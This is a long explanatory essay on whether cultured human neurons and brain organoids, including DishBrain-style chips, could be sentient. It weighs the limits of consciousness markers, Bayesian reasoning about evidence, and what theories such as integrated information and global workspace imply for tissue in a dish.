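The number of neurons limits what a network can do, but only loosely. If each neuron is simply on or off, a network of N neurons has 2ᴺ possible patterns. Ten neurons have 1,024, and the 302 neurons of a roundworm have about 8 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So hardly any network is too small to have enough different states. Specific tasks set more useful limits. Four neurons can compare small numbers of shapes, but they can't also keep a map of a body with separate places for six legs and two wings. If a theory requires such a map for pain, then four neurons are too few, a roundworm's 302 may be too few, and a culture of 800,000 has enough in principle. Only recordings and experiments could show whether the culture has such a map.

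A higher neuron count can also be a reason to re-examine the tissue. An organoid with 14 million neurons would have as many as a mouse's cortex. It would not be equivalent to a mouse's cortex, but it would have room for circuits that would not fit in a smaller piece, and it would probably need a blood supply or some substitute to survive. Researchers who grew such an organoid would have good reason to check which cell types it contained, whether distant parts exchanged signals in both directions and whether it received input from outside. They would have much less reason to run these checks on twenty separate chips with the same total number of neurons.

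## Why can sentience in a dish be neither proved nor disproved?

Nobody has ever observed another creature's pain. A dentist infers that a patient is in pain because he flinches, says that it hurts and has nerves much like her own. Philosophers call the difficulty of justifying such inferences the *problem of other minds*. *Locating Consciousness* points out that if experience could be publicly measured, there would be no puzzle about whether fish feel pain.

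The dentist relies on report, behaviour and biological similarity, and these agree, so she has no practical reason for doubt. A newborn can't report anything, but it cries, and it has a human brain and body. A bee can't report anything either, and its biology is less like ours, but its behaviour is enough to keep people arguing about whether insects are sentient.

A culture of neurons can't report whether it feels anything. Software could print "ouch" whenever a certain patch of the chip became active, but a programmer would have chosen both the patch and the word. The culture's behaviour is slightly better evidence. DishBrain's cultures seemed to avoid random pulses, but bacteria avoid things too. Phenol attracts *Escherichia coli* and repels a species of *Salmonella*, and few people conclude from this that either bacterium feels pleasure or pain.

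The best argument that a culture could be sentient is its biological similarity to us. Its cells have the same genes, membrane channels and kinds of synapse as cells in a human brain, so they are more like ours than a bee's cells are. But most of this resemblance disappears above the level of the cell. The word "human" can also mislead, because it describes where the cells came from. If a culture had experiences, we would have no good reason to expect them to be like a person's, since it has never had a human body or lived a human life.

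### Who tests the test?

An obvious remedy is a test that doesn't depend on a subject reporting its experience. Researchers could look for a brain signal that appears when people say they saw something and disappears when they say they didn't, then look for the same signal in a dish.

Anyone relying on such a test needs to know how often it detects consciousness that is present and how often it gives a false alarm. The makers of a pregnancy test can measure both by trying it on women known to be pregnant and women known not to be. Nobody has neuron cultures known to feel something, or cultures known to feel nothing. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* notes that most studies of this kind use neurotypical adults and rely on their reports. A test could therefore be nearly perfect in a hospital and still have an unknown error rate in isolated tissue, which is called the *validation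 problem*.

Even the human calibration is imperfect, because people differ in how sure they need to be before they say "I saw it", and the same person can become more or less cautious. *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’* describes how such shifts make researchers over- or underestimate conscious and unconscious processing in brain data.

Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, identify a less obvious flaw in most tests. The tests compare conscious processing with *unconscious* processing, which is what a conscious person's brain does without awareness. But the question about a culture is whether it is *nonconscious*, meaning that it has no experience at all, and a nonconscious system needn't resemble unconscious processing in a conscious brain. Browning and Veit compare the mistake to looking for the marks of life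 by studying living and dead animals. Because dead animals decompose, someone might conclude that anything that doesn't decompose is alive, including rocks.

The mismatch can produce errors in both directions. A system built differently might not need consciousness for a task that people can do only consciously. Conversely, some tasks that people do unconsciously might still require a conscious mind in the background. A commuter may drive home and remember nothing of the trip, but perhaps she needed consciousness to learn to drive.

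Browning and Veit also point out that every known case of consciousness comes from related life on one planet. Even traits that seem to have evolved separately may share an origin. Biologists once thought animal eyes had arisen many times independently, then found that the same gene, PAX6, helps control their development. So a feature that all known conscious animals share might be necessary for consciousness, or just something they happened to inherit.

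They are more optimistic about testing animals than machines, because animals share anatomy and evolutionary history with us. Neuron cultures fall between the two. Evolution shaped their cells to work in a brain inside a body, but a flat layer of neurons on a chip has no evolutionary history of its own.

### Experience, or just processing?

In May 2026, Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel, Jun Seo Hwang, Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux argued in the journal *Neuron* that the standard experiments may not isolate experience even in people. AlphaGalileo's *Can AI Really Be Conscious?*, a press release from Lau's institute in South Korea, explains the problem using binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different image and the viewer sees one for a while, then the other. When the viewer stops experiencing an image, the brain also processes it less and may no longer register what kind of thing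 it shows. A brain signal that disappears at the same moment could therefore be a sign of either experience or thorough processing.

The team makes the same complaint about two other common methods, hiding a picture by flashing another straight after it and using stimuli so faint that people only sometimes notice them. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Can Neuroscience Measure True AI Consciousness?*, most strong claims about consciousness in animals, fetuses, organoids and AI rest on markers that track a general capacity for information processing. The website's own summary goes further and calls current methods "fundamentally incapable" of reliably measuring experience, while the institute says only that they "may not yet be capable" of answering such questions.

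This confusion would matter a great deal for neurons on chips, because their owners want them to process information. As engineers got better at training cultures, a marker of processing would go up whether or not the tissue was any closer to feeling anything.

Lau and his colleagues recommend studying cases in which experience and processing separate, such as blindsight and hemispatial neglect. Patients with hemispatial neglect fail to notice things on one side but sometimes act as if the information had reached them. The Brighter Side of News' *As AI systems evolve could they really become conscious?* describes an opposite example from the paper, in which people often feel that they see more detail at the edge of their vision than their visual system processes.

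If researchers could keep the processing roughly equal while varying whether a person had the experience, whatever changed in the brain would be a much better candidate for a marker of experience. But such studies still need someone to report the difference. Researchers identify blindsight, for example, partly from the patient's report that he sees nothing. Better experiments could calibrate these markers better in humans, but would still leave open whether the calibration holds for neurons in a dish.

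### The thermometer defence

Other consciousness researchers, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, argue that trust in measures of consciousness can build gradually. Massimini helped develop perturbational complexity, one of the measures they defend.

The best evidence for measures of consciousness comes from delayed reports. The anaesthetic ketamine can leave patients unresponsive during surgery, yet some later describe vivid, sometimes terrifying experiences. If a measure indicated consciousness while the patient was unresponsive, the later report confirms it. Reports of dreams allow the same check. Researchers can then try the measure on brain-injured patients who can't respond, and trust it more if it agrees with other measures and with a theory whose other predictions have been correct.

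Bayne and colleagues compare the problem of testing for sentience to the history of the thermometer. Early investigators had no independent way to check whether an instrument measured temperature, so they had to begin with what felt hot or cold. Once they had instruments that agreed with one another, they could use them to correct those sensations. For example, a deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, though its temperature hardly changes. Later instruments could measure the temperature of things too hot to touch, such as furnaces.

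The comparison with thermometers shows that a measure can be useful before it has a perfect standard to check against. But scientists extended thermometers to furnace temperatures in overlapping steps, checking each new instrument against an older one in the range both could measure. For consciousness, the overlap extends from people who are awake to dreamers who wake up, and then to patients who recover, but it stops at systems that will never report anything. In *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, McKilliam argues that both refining measures step by step and testing theories face serious challenges in this field.

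Bayne and colleagues accept much of this for organoids. They warn that looking for humanlike activity could lead researchers to attribute consciousness where there is none, or to miss it if it takes an unfamiliar form. They still think it would be highly suggestive if a measure that works well in humans gave similar results in other systems. That seems right for a monkey, but it is much less clear for tissue with no brain-like anatomy.

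### Arguing from animals

Most people judge by analogy with humans that mice feel pain. The simplest argument that organoids are sentient extends this analogy. Mammals feel, and a cortical organoid contains the same kind of tissue as a mammal's cortex, so perhaps it feels too. This argument works only if the similarities it relies on are the ones that matter for feeling.

A mouse brain has 29 main classes of neuron, divided into more than 300 subclasses and arranged in distinct regions. Organoids grow to about four millimetres across and often have a dead core. Cortical organoids and flat cortical cultures have no *nociceptors*, the nerve endings that detect damage, and no pathways from nociceptors to regions that combine information from the senses.

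Researchers who assess crabs, octopuses and insects use a more careful version of the argument, with eight criteria. Three concern the nervous system: whether the animal has nociceptors, whether parts of its brain combine information from different senses, and whether the nociceptors are connected to those parts. The other five concern behaviour, such as nursing a wound, putting up with harm for a large enough reward, or learning to seek out a painkiller. A cortical organoid might meet the criterion about combining information, on a generous reading, but it has no behaviour to test against the other five.

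In theory, a culture in a closed loop could do better. Engineers could let it release a painkiller into its own dish, and it might learn to do so whenever certain pulses arrived. In a crab, such behaviour would be fairly good evidence of sentience, since the crab has nerves that detect injury and a body that it evolved to protect. In the culture, it would be weaker evidence, because the engineers would have provided the means of releasing the drug and decided which pulses stood for injury. A simple controller could also learn to release the drug when those pulses arrived.

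Two other arguments for sentience in organoids avoid the comparison with animals. One starts from a theory of how brains produce consciousness, but there are more than twenty such theories, they disagree about what counts as a sign of consciousness, and many assume a brain with specialised regions. The other starts from *panpsychism*, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. If every neuron has some trace of experience, then a dish of neurons contains experience, as does the cerebellum. But it wouldn't follow that the dish has a single point of view or that any of its experience is unpleasant. To settle either question, a panpsychist would still need theories of the brain or comparisons with animals.

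### Silence is not absence

A neuron culture fails nearly every criterion used to judge sentience in animals, but one such criterion is tending a wound, which something without limbs couldn't do even if it were in pain. Neurologists know of people who similarly can't show what they feel through their behavior.

A stroke in the brainstem can cause *locked-in syndrome*, which leaves patients able only to blink and move their eyes up and down. They can hold conversations by blinking. Some lose even these movements, and there is every reason to think that they remain conscious. In severe cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain, patients can be completely paralysed, lose most sensation, and appear to be brain-dead. Some who recover remember being vividly conscious while completely paralysed.

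Bayne and colleagues define an *island of awareness* as a conscious system that isn't shaped by input from the body or the outside world and can't express itself through movement. They ask whether consciousness could survive if this separation were permanent and total. One candidate is the disconnected half of a brain after hemispherotomy, an operation for severe childhood epilepsy in which surgeons cut the damaged hemisphere's connections but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. Another is a brain outside a body. Vrselja and colleagues restored some circulation and cell function in brains taken from pigs up to four hours after death. They detected no brain-wide electrical activity, but the fluid they used contained substances that suppress it.

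Organoids are the third candidate, and Bayne and colleagues leave open whether they could be conscious. An organoid has never interacted with the world, which may be necessary for consciousness to develop, but it also hasn't been violently disrupted, as a severed hemisphere has. An organoid in an incubator fits their definition better than a culture playing Pong, which has limited input and output.

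Isolated pieces of cortex give some reason to doubt that neurons in a dish are sentient. Timofeev and colleagues cut slabs of living cortex off from the rest of the brain. In a slab of 10 by 6 millimetres, bursts of activity occurred only about once every 10 to 30 seconds, while a slab of 30 by 20 millimetres developed a slow rhythm of about one cycle per second, like that of dreamless sleep. Bayne and colleagues suggest that stimulation might replace some of the missing input and perhaps restore a form of consciousness. Neurons on chips receive stimulation, but nobody has shown that it has this effect.

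These cases show that a doctor can't infer unconsciousness from silence. But a body and years of experience had shaped the patients' brains before the connection failed, so the cases don't make silence a reason to suspect that a culture feels anything.

### How far a marker could move the odds

Evidence can change the probability that a culture is sentient without proving it either way. *Bayes' rule* shows by how much. If S means that a system is sentient and M means that it shows some marker, then

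P(S | M) = P(M | S) × P(S) ÷ [P(M | S) × P(S) + P(M | not S) × P(not S)]

P(S) is the *prior*, the probability before the test. P(S | M) is the *posterior*, the probability after the marker is observed. P(M | not S) is the false-positive rate.

Suppose the prior probability that a system is sentient is 1%, and 90% of sentient systems show the marker. Out of 1,000 systems, 10 are sentient, and 9 of those show the marker. If the false-positive rate is 20%, 198 of the 990 non-sentient systems also show it, so only 9 of the 207 systems with the marker, or about 4%, are sentient. If the false-positive rate is 1%, about 10 of the 990 show it, and the probability that a system with the marker is sentient rises to about 48%.

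| Prior | Posterior if 20% of non-sentient systems show the marker | Posterior if 1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 8% |
| 1% | 4% | 48% |
| 10% | 33% | 91% |

The same positive result can therefore leave the probability of sentience below half a percent or raise it above 90%. If Lau and his colleagues are right that many markers track processing, the false-positive rate among busy, well-trained cultures could be as high as 90%. At that rate, the marker would be equally common in systems that feel and systems that don't, so finding it would not change the probability of sentience.

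The absence of a marker can also be weak evidence. With a 1% prior probability of sentience and a 1% false-positive rate, a missing marker lowers the probability to about 0.1% if 90% of sentient cultures would have shown it, but only to 0.9% if 10% would have. Similarly, completely paralysed patients can't move even if they are conscious, so a doctor can't infer anything about their consciousness from their stillness.

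No one has identified a marker that only a sentient system could show, which proof would require, or one that every sentient system must show, which disproof would require.

Browning and Veit recommend combining several lines of evidence, which strengthens the case if their errors are independent. For example, if three markers each appear in 90% of sentient systems and 20% of others, and their errors are independent, finding all three raises the probability of sentience from 1% to 48%. If all three rest on the same mistaken assumption and go wrong together, the first raises the probability to 4% and the other two add nothing. Browning and Veit think nearly all current indicators share the assumption that the difference between conscious and unconscious processing in humans is the same as the difference between having a mind and not having one.

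Researchers could check for false positives by looking for each proposed marker in systems that almost everyone agrees feel nothing, such as gels, kidney cells and simple simulated networks. Finding a marker in a gel would cast doubt on it. But a marker that never appeared in gels might still be common in neurons that feel nothing, so these tests would not show how often it gives false positives in neurons, which is what researchers need to know.

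The prior is no easier to settle. Bayes' rule determines how far a result should change someone's belief, but not what they should believe beforehand. Undark reports that Alysson Muotri, who grows organoids at the University of California, San Diego, thinks they may already be conscious in "their own way". Hank Greely isn't worried yet, though he would be more concerned about an assembloid of twenty carefully chosen organoids, which might be about the size of a mouse brain.

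### Is the question meaningless?

Whether a culture is sentient is a real question even if no experiment can settle it. In the 1920s and 1930s, some philosophers held that a statement about the world has meaning only if observation could verify it. Taken strictly, this principle would make "other people feel pain" meaningless. It also gives an odd result for the patient with Guillain–Barré syndrome. Nobody at the bedside could verify that he was conscious while he was paralysed, but when he recovered and said so, he was describing something that had been true all along. A culture will never recover and tell anyone, which limits the evidence but doesn't make the question less meaningful.

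Scientists can test some claims about consciousness in humans, so the field as a whole isn't *unscientific*. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium) describes an experiment with 256 people. Supporters of two rival theories published conflicting predictions beforehand, and the results challenged both theories. No such experiment has been done on a dish of neurons.

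*Consciousness science as a marketplace of rationalizations* (Mazor, 2026) argues that predictions about experience in other beings are often untestable, and that this is dangerous because so much seems to depend on them morally. Researchers may end up producing theories that justify what people already do. This could happen with neuron cultures. A company that sells thousands of them would find it convenient if they felt nothing, a campaigner who wants them banned would prefer that they felt something, and neither would have to worry much about an experiment proving them wrong.

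Researchers can reduce this danger by saying in advance which result would change their estimate, in which direction and roughly how far. They also need to be careful with the word "possible". "It is possible that this culture is sentient" may mean only that nobody has ruled it out, which is equally true of a thermostat. It may also mean that there is some reason to suspect it. The impossibility of disproof supports only the first claim, which is not enough to justify regulation.

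## What do theories of consciousness imply about cultured neurons?

A theory of consciousness could give researchers a reason to suspect that a culture feels something, beyond the bare possibility that it does. They can't look for experience in a dish, but they can look for the mechanism that produces it according to the theory. That mechanism differs from theory to theory, though, and a piece of tissue can have one without having another.

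*Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness* (Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues, 2022) sorts theories of consciousness by how readily they allow that brain organoids could be conscious. On liberal theories, organoids that exist today may already be conscious. On intermediate theories, the answer depends on how far the organoid has developed. On conservative theories, no organoid without a body could be conscious, however complex it became. Nearly all published applications of the theories concern organoids. An exception is *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* (Montoya and Montoya, 2023), which applies them to DishBrain. Despite the paper's title, DishBrain's cultures were flat layers of cells, not organoids.

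### Integrated information theory

The theory most favourable to consciousness in simple tissue comes from Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist. He starts with experience and asks what a physical system must be like to have it, whereas most researchers start with the brain and ask which of its activities accompany experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) lists five features that supporters consider true of every experience: it exists for whoever has it, it is specific, it is a single whole, it has definite limits, and it has a structure. The theory turns each feature into a requirement on how the parts of a physical system affect one another.

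The unity of experience matters most for cultured neurons. Someone who looks at a red ball sees its redness and roundness in a single experience. Tononi infers that the system behind the experience must also be unified, rather than a collection of independent parts. He measures this unity with *integrated information*, written Φ (the Greek letter phi). Φ is roughly how much influence over its own states the system would lose if it were cut in two at its weakest point.

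Two units, A and B, can illustrate this. Each is either on or off and updates once a second. In a *loop*, each copies the other, so if A is on and B is off now, A will be off and B on a second later. Someone who knows the loop's present state can predict whether each unit will be on next, which is two bits of information, one per unit. In a *chain*, B copies A, but A follows coin flips from outside, so the present state predicts only what B will do, which is one bit.

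Now cut one connection at a time, replacing whatever it carried with coin flips, and count the bits of prediction lost.

| Connection cut | Loss in the loop | Loss in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| From A to B | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| From B to A | 1 bit | 0 bits, since there is no such connection |
| Smallest loss | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Φ depends on the smallest loss, so in this simplified version the loop has a Φ of one bit and the chain has none. A affects B in the chain, but B makes no difference to A, so the pair has no hold over itself as a whole. (The full calculation also looks backwards, at what the present state reveals about the previous one, and measures information differently.)

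The same thing happens at any size. A network without loops always has a place to cut where every connection runs the same way, so its Φ is zero even if it has a million neurons. Two units in a loop beat it. The theory is therefore very generous to small things, and supporters accept that even a photodiode, a simple light sensor, could have a minimal experience. Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, add thermostats and expander graphs to the list. (An expander graph is a network in which any even-sized split severs many connections.)

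### Why nobody can calculate Φ for a culture

To find the weakest point, one has to compare the ways of cutting the network in two. Two units can be split in one way, three units in three ways and four units in seven. For n units, the number is

2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1

which for the 302 neurons of a roundworm is about 4 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that checked a trillion splits a second would need about 10⁶¹ times the age of the universe. Even that assumes that somebody knows how the worm's nervous system would behave from each of its possible states. The theory also requires the search to cover every group of neurons within the network, to find the group with the highest Φ. In practice, researchers calculate exact values only for networks of about a dozen units. For a culture of 800,000 neurons, the number of splits has more than 240,000 digits, and the chip records from a few dozen places.

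Montoya and Montoya nevertheless conclude that DishBrain's Φ was plainly above zero, and probably high. They infer this from the neurons' firing rates, their responses to the ball and their better play when the input carried more information. But firing rates can't establish that Φ is above zero, as the two-unit example shows. If the loop starts with one unit on and the other off, each unit is on half the time. Each unit in the chain is also on half the time, on average, yet the loop has a Φ of one bit and the chain has a Φ of zero. Responses to input can't establish it either, because the chain also responds to input.

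Montoya and Montoya are probably still right that Φ is above zero, for the simpler reason that neurons in a dish connect to neighbours in every direction. It is hard to imagine hundreds of thousands of them doing so without forming a loop. Niikawa and colleagues conclude much the same about existing organoids, but note that an organoid without feedback loops would be an exception. So if integrated information theory is true, nearly every living culture has some experience.

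That experience might be tiny, and it needn't belong to the culture as a whole. Under the theory, a group of elements is conscious only if no overlapping group has a higher Φ. A flat layer with dense local connections and weak distant ones might therefore contain thousands of small, separate subjects. How many there were, and how much each experienced, would depend on wiring that nobody has mapped.

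A Φ above zero also would not make a culture sentient. Owen, Huang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* that, under integrated information theory, an organoid feels pain only if its pattern of causes and effects resembles the one that accompanies pain in a human brain. Researchers have not identified that pattern in humans, so they cannot test a culture for it.

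Owen and colleagues also ask whether a kidney organoid could be conscious. The theory doesn't restrict Φ to neurons, so an organoid made of kidney cells could be conscious if its cells affected one another in the right way. Supporters must either accept this or hope to show that only neurons qualify. The question is relevant to existing experiments, because Kagan's team used kidney cells as an inert control for the Pong experiment.

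A culture's success at Pong hardly affects whether integrated information theory counts it as conscious. Lavazza (2020), in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, stresses that the theory doesn't require an outside world, and supporters often cite the dreaming brain, which has vivid experiences while mostly cut off from its surroundings. The game links the tissue to a computer and back, but through so few channels that this link would be an obvious place to divide the system when calculating Φ (integrated information). The group with the highest Φ would almost certainly lie inside the tissue, whether the culture was playing or idle. Training could raise or lower Φ by changing the synapses, but we couldn't tell which from a better score.

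### Broadcasting to the whole brain

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed *global workspace theory* in the 1980s, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others later connected it to the anatomy of the cortex. On this theory, the brain has many specialised systems, such as those for vision, memory and speech, which work mostly unconsciously. They compete to put information into a workspace that can hold very little at once. The workspace broadcasts whatever gets in to all the other systems, and this availability makes the information conscious. For example, someone at a noisy party may notice nothing of a nearby conversation until it includes her name. She can then remember hearing her name, turn towards the speaker and talk about what she heard.

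On global workspace theory, an organoid would need a workspace, specialised systems and connections in both directions between them to be conscious. Owen and colleagues note that these needn't look like their human counterparts, since on this theory even a computer could be conscious if it broadcast information in the right way.

Lavazza thinks organoids are too small to form a workspace, because in people the workspace depends on fibres several centimetres long, which can't exist in tissue a few millimetres across. But the fibres' length may not be essential to what they do. They are long in people because the areas they connect are far apart, and in a bee-sized brain much shorter fibres could reach everything. Owen and colleagues mention that a few units might be enough to form a workspace.

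The lack of specialised systems is a better objection, because a broadcast needs content and receivers that do different things with it. Neuroscientists identified Broca's area as a speech area by linking it to people's speech, but an organoid has no speech, sight or movement that could show what its parts are for.

Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, give more weight to the coordinated, synchronous activity that organoids produce. They think that as this activity spreads across larger networks, it will become harder to dismiss the idea that organoids meet the theory's requirements. However, neurons that all fire together pass little information to each other. Activity also spreads across large areas of the brain in an epileptic seizure, and people often lose consciousness during one.

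Montoya and Montoya credit the flat cultures in DishBrain with a minimal attention system and a simple motor system, but find no long-term memory and nothing that assigns value. Crediting them with a motor system is generous, since the areas were "motor" only because programmers had labelled them so. Flat cultures currently fail the theory's test, and so do ordinary organoids.

Assembloids might eventually meet workspace theory's requirements, because researchers could grow a candidate workspace and several specialised regions separately and then join them. Lavazza discusses such constructions in a later paper, *‘Consciousnessoids’*. Owen and colleagues ask workspace theorists to say how many specialised systems are enough, and whether one or two would do. Without an answer, researchers can't tell which assembloid would be the first to qualify.

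### Feedback and self-monitoring

Victor Lamme's *recurrent processing theory* requires less for consciousness than a workspace. When a person sees a cup, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas and on towards the areas that control movement. Lamme thinks this first sweep is unconscious. Later areas then send signals back to earlier ones, which helps bind the cup's edges, colour and position into one object. He thinks the experience of seeing the cup arises from this exchange, even if the person can't report it.

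Montoya and Montoya argue that DishBrain's cultures can produce at most the forward sweep, because they have no cortical layers or higher areas to send signals back. This is slightly misleading, since a flat culture almost certainly has plenty of feedback between individual neurons, even though it lacks a series of sensory areas for the feedback to connect. If any feedback among neurons is enough, Lamme's theory becomes nearly as liberal as Tononi's. But Lamme's own examples suggest that the feedback has to combine features of something perceived, and no one has shown this in a flat culture or an organoid in an incubator.

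According to *higher-order theories*, a state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. A brain might register red and even respond to it, but the person sees red consciously only if another process represents her as seeing it. Many supporters locate that process in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Niikawa and colleagues suggest that a developing brain first represents the outside world and only later represents its own representations. An organoid that reached only the first stage could be conscious on a first-order theory but not on a higher-order one. No one has shown that a culture or organoid monitors its own states in this way.

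Owen and colleagues also consider the *temporal circuit hypothesis*, according to which consciousness depends on the brain alternating between a network concerned with the self and one concerned with the surroundings. This requires a self. Researchers can assume that humans have one, but they would first have to establish that an organoid does, and Owen and colleagues don't know how they would do that.

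### Bodies and living cells

The most conservative theories tie consciousness to the body. *Enactive* theorists hold that experience is partly skilled interaction between an organism and its environment. Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli compared a brain without a body to a stomach without one, which wouldn't be digesting anything even if it went through all the usual motions. On this view, size and internal complexity can't make up for the missing body.

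Croxford and Bayne don't think the comparison settles the matter, although they also doubt that organoids are conscious. Perceiving a tree requires a tree, but people can also hallucinate, dream of or imagine one, so a theory that fits perception may not fit these other experiences.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, ties consciousness to life rather than to movement. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that brains evolved to keep bodies alive by predicting and controlling variables such as heart rate and blood chemistry, and that basic feelings come from this regulation. He also doubts that what a neuron computes can be separated from what it does to stay alive. He uses this view, which he calls *biological naturalism*, mainly to argue against expecting consciousness in computers.

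Cultured neurons do better than computers by this standard because they are alive. They burn glucose, maintain their membranes and die if conditions go wrong. Niikawa and colleagues also note that a biological naturalist might count an organoid's human genes and brain-like development in favour of its being conscious. But on Seth's account, feelings come from regulating a living body, and a culture has no body to regulate. In a CL1, the machine controls the temperature, gases and nutrients. So Seth's view removes one reason to think a culture can't be conscious, but gives little reason to think it is.

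Björn Merker's midbrain theory, which the comparison with insects relied on, also involves the body. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, Birch (2024) points out that people widely agree a brain-dead human isn't sentient, and that current organoids also lack a functioning brainstem. He thinks scepticism about current organoids is appropriate, but that it would be unwise to dismiss sentience in future ones.

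Birch and Heather Browning earlier suggested that, on Merker's theory, an organoid with a functioning midbrain could reasonably be suspected of being conscious. Croxford and Bayne disagree. They read Merker as saying that the midbrain matters because it builds a model of an animal in its surroundings, and isolated midbrain tissue has nothing to build one from. On their reading, the brainstem component of Kathuria's assembloid is roughly the right kind of part, but nobody has shown that it builds such a model.

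### The case against organoid consciousness

Croxford and Bayne don't rest their case on a single theory, since none commands general agreement. They look for conditions that most theories share and argue that organoids without sensory input or motor output fail them. Their first argument concerns embodiment:

1. Only a brain with a history of having a body and interacting with the world has a genuine chance of supporting consciousness.
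2. An organoid in an incubator has no such history.
3. So it has no genuine chance of supporting consciousness.

The second premise is true of most organoids, so the argument depends on the first. Croxford and Bayne point out that every brain known to be conscious has had a body. Dreams are no exception, because the dreamer's brain has had years of waking life. They also argue that brains need input to develop properly. Children born with cataracts in both eyes never gain normal vision if the cataracts are removed after the age of ten, while adults who develop cataracts see normally as soon as surgeons remove them, even decades later.

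The first of these points is open to Browning and Veit's objection that a feature shared by every known conscious creature may be incidental. For example, all their brains have also had a blood supply. The cataract patients were conscious before surgery and could see afterwards, though badly, so their case shows only that missing input can damage one kind of perception. The argument needs evidence that missing all input prevents experience altogether.

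It is also unclear why history should matter in itself. Suppose someone could build an exact copy of a sleeping adult's brain, cell by cell. The copy would have no past, but on any theory that explains experience by what happens inside the head, it should dream just as the original does. On those theories, a bodily history matters because it is how brains usually get the right wiring. Croxford and Bayne come close to conceding this. They compare consciousness to the ability to read, which a creature could conceivably have without ever seeing a written word, but which in practice comes only from contact with written words. So the premise is best read as a claim about what is likely. It gives a good reason to doubt that an organoid will develop the right wiring by itself, but it does not rule out engineers producing that wiring in some other way.

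Wood and colleagues think organoids may develop further by themselves than this suggests. Heart organoids start to beat once they are mature enough, and brain organoids already contain scattered cells with markers of the prefrontal cortex and the occipital lobe, although they lack the layers and large-scale structure of a brain. Wood and colleagues ask why consciousness should be the one brain function that fails to appear as the tissue matures. But the heart comparison can also be used against them, because a heart organoid beats but has no body to pump blood around. Mature brain tissue might be conscious on its own if consciousness is like beating, but not if it is like pumping. Growing better organoids won't settle which comparison is right.

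Croxford and Bayne's second argument concerns *representations*, states that stand for something else, as a map stands for a town:

1. Only systems that have representations can be conscious.
2. A physical state is a representation only if something uses it, or is ready to use it, as one.
3. It is very unlikely that anything in an isolated organoid uses its activity in this way.
4. So an isolated organoid is very unlikely to be conscious.

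This argument is better than the first because it doesn't depend on the tissue's past, and researchers could in principle check the third premise. Workspace, recurrent and higher-order theorists all accept something like the first premise. The second is also plausible, because if the tide happened to arrange seaweed into a map of the coast, the seaweed wouldn't represent the coast until somebody used it to navigate. Similarly, an organoid might contain firing patterns like those that represent a hand in a human brain, without representing anything.

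Croxford and Bayne acknowledge that integrated information theorists can reject both arguments, but they reply that anyone who takes precautions with organoids because of that theory should also take them with thermostats. This is a fair objection to basing precautions on the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

Another objection is that only whole subjects can be conscious. In an interview with Undark, Matthew Owen, a philosopher and the lead author of the 2023 article on organoids, discussed two views of consciousness. If consciousness is a pattern of brain activity, reproducing the pattern in an organoid would reproduce the consciousness. If it belongs to the person who has the brain, an organoid can't have it, because an organoid is only a part. But an organoid has never been part of a larger organism, so anyone who takes the second view still has to explain why it couldn't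 be a very simple subject of its own.

### Can a game or a robot serve as a body?

Croxford and Bayne limit their conclusion to organoids without input or output. They exclude tissue connected to a robot or a computer, which they say might meet both their conditions and might deserve caution. Their case against consciousness therefore doesn't cover DishBrain, or a CL1 that is running a game.

A closed loop supplies a little of what embodied theories require, since the tissue's activity has consequences that it could learn. But the DishBrain cultures that played for three days interacted this way for only three hours in total, through eight electrodes, whereas a person's brain has interacted with the world through millions of nerve fibres since before birth.

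Replacing the game with a robot makes little difference by itself. A robot dog moves through a real room, but the neurons still receive pulses, and nothing in the dish would differ if a simulation sent the same pulses. A robot would help only if its sensors provided richer input, or input that depended more closely on what the tissue did. Organoids can also have biological inputs and outputs. Some have grown cells that respond to light, and Lavazza describes organoid tissue that was joined to a piece of mouse spinal cord and made nearby muscle contract.

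None of this gives the tissue a body in Seth's sense. A robot dog can fall downstairs without harming the neurons. Engineers could come closer by letting the culture's activity control its own supply of glucose, so that some patterns of firing kept the cells healthy and others starved them. If Seth is right, this experiment would be ethically worse than Pong, because it would add what he thinks gives rise to feelings.

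Representation is harder to judge. In DishBrain, the decoder used the neurons' firing to guide behaviour. But if the culture alone is supposed to be conscious, whatever uses the representation should be in the culture too. Researchers could look for one group of neurons that tracks the ball and a second group that uses the first group's activity to choose where to move. If silencing the first group made the second steer wrongly, and pulses that imitated the first group's activity restored correct steering, that would be fairly good evidence that the culture represented the ball. Representing the ball would meet one condition for consciousness that many theories share and that self-driving cars already meet.

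### How well supported are the theories?

The most thorough comparison of workspace and integrated information theory so far is the Cogitate Consortium's experiment, published in Nature in 2025. Supporters of both theories committed to predictions in advance, and researchers who favoured neither ran the tests. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while the teams recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in some epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull.

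Integrated information theorists expected areas at the back of the brain to stay active and synchronised for as long as the picture was visible. Workspace theorists expected a short burst of activity involving the prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared, and another when it disappeared.

The results partly supported each side. Some areas at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was shown, but the predicted lasting synchrony among them was missing. The frontal areas carried information about what kind of thing people saw, but little about some other details, such as which way a face was turned. The predicted burst of activity when the picture vanished was mostly absent.

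Even a clear victory would have told us little about neurons in a dish. The participants were awake and saw the pictures clearly, so the experiment compared different contents of consciousness rather than a conscious system with one that had no experience. The predictions were also about particular parts of the human brain, so integrated information theory could be wrong about the back of the cortex and still be right that loops produce experience, or the reverse.

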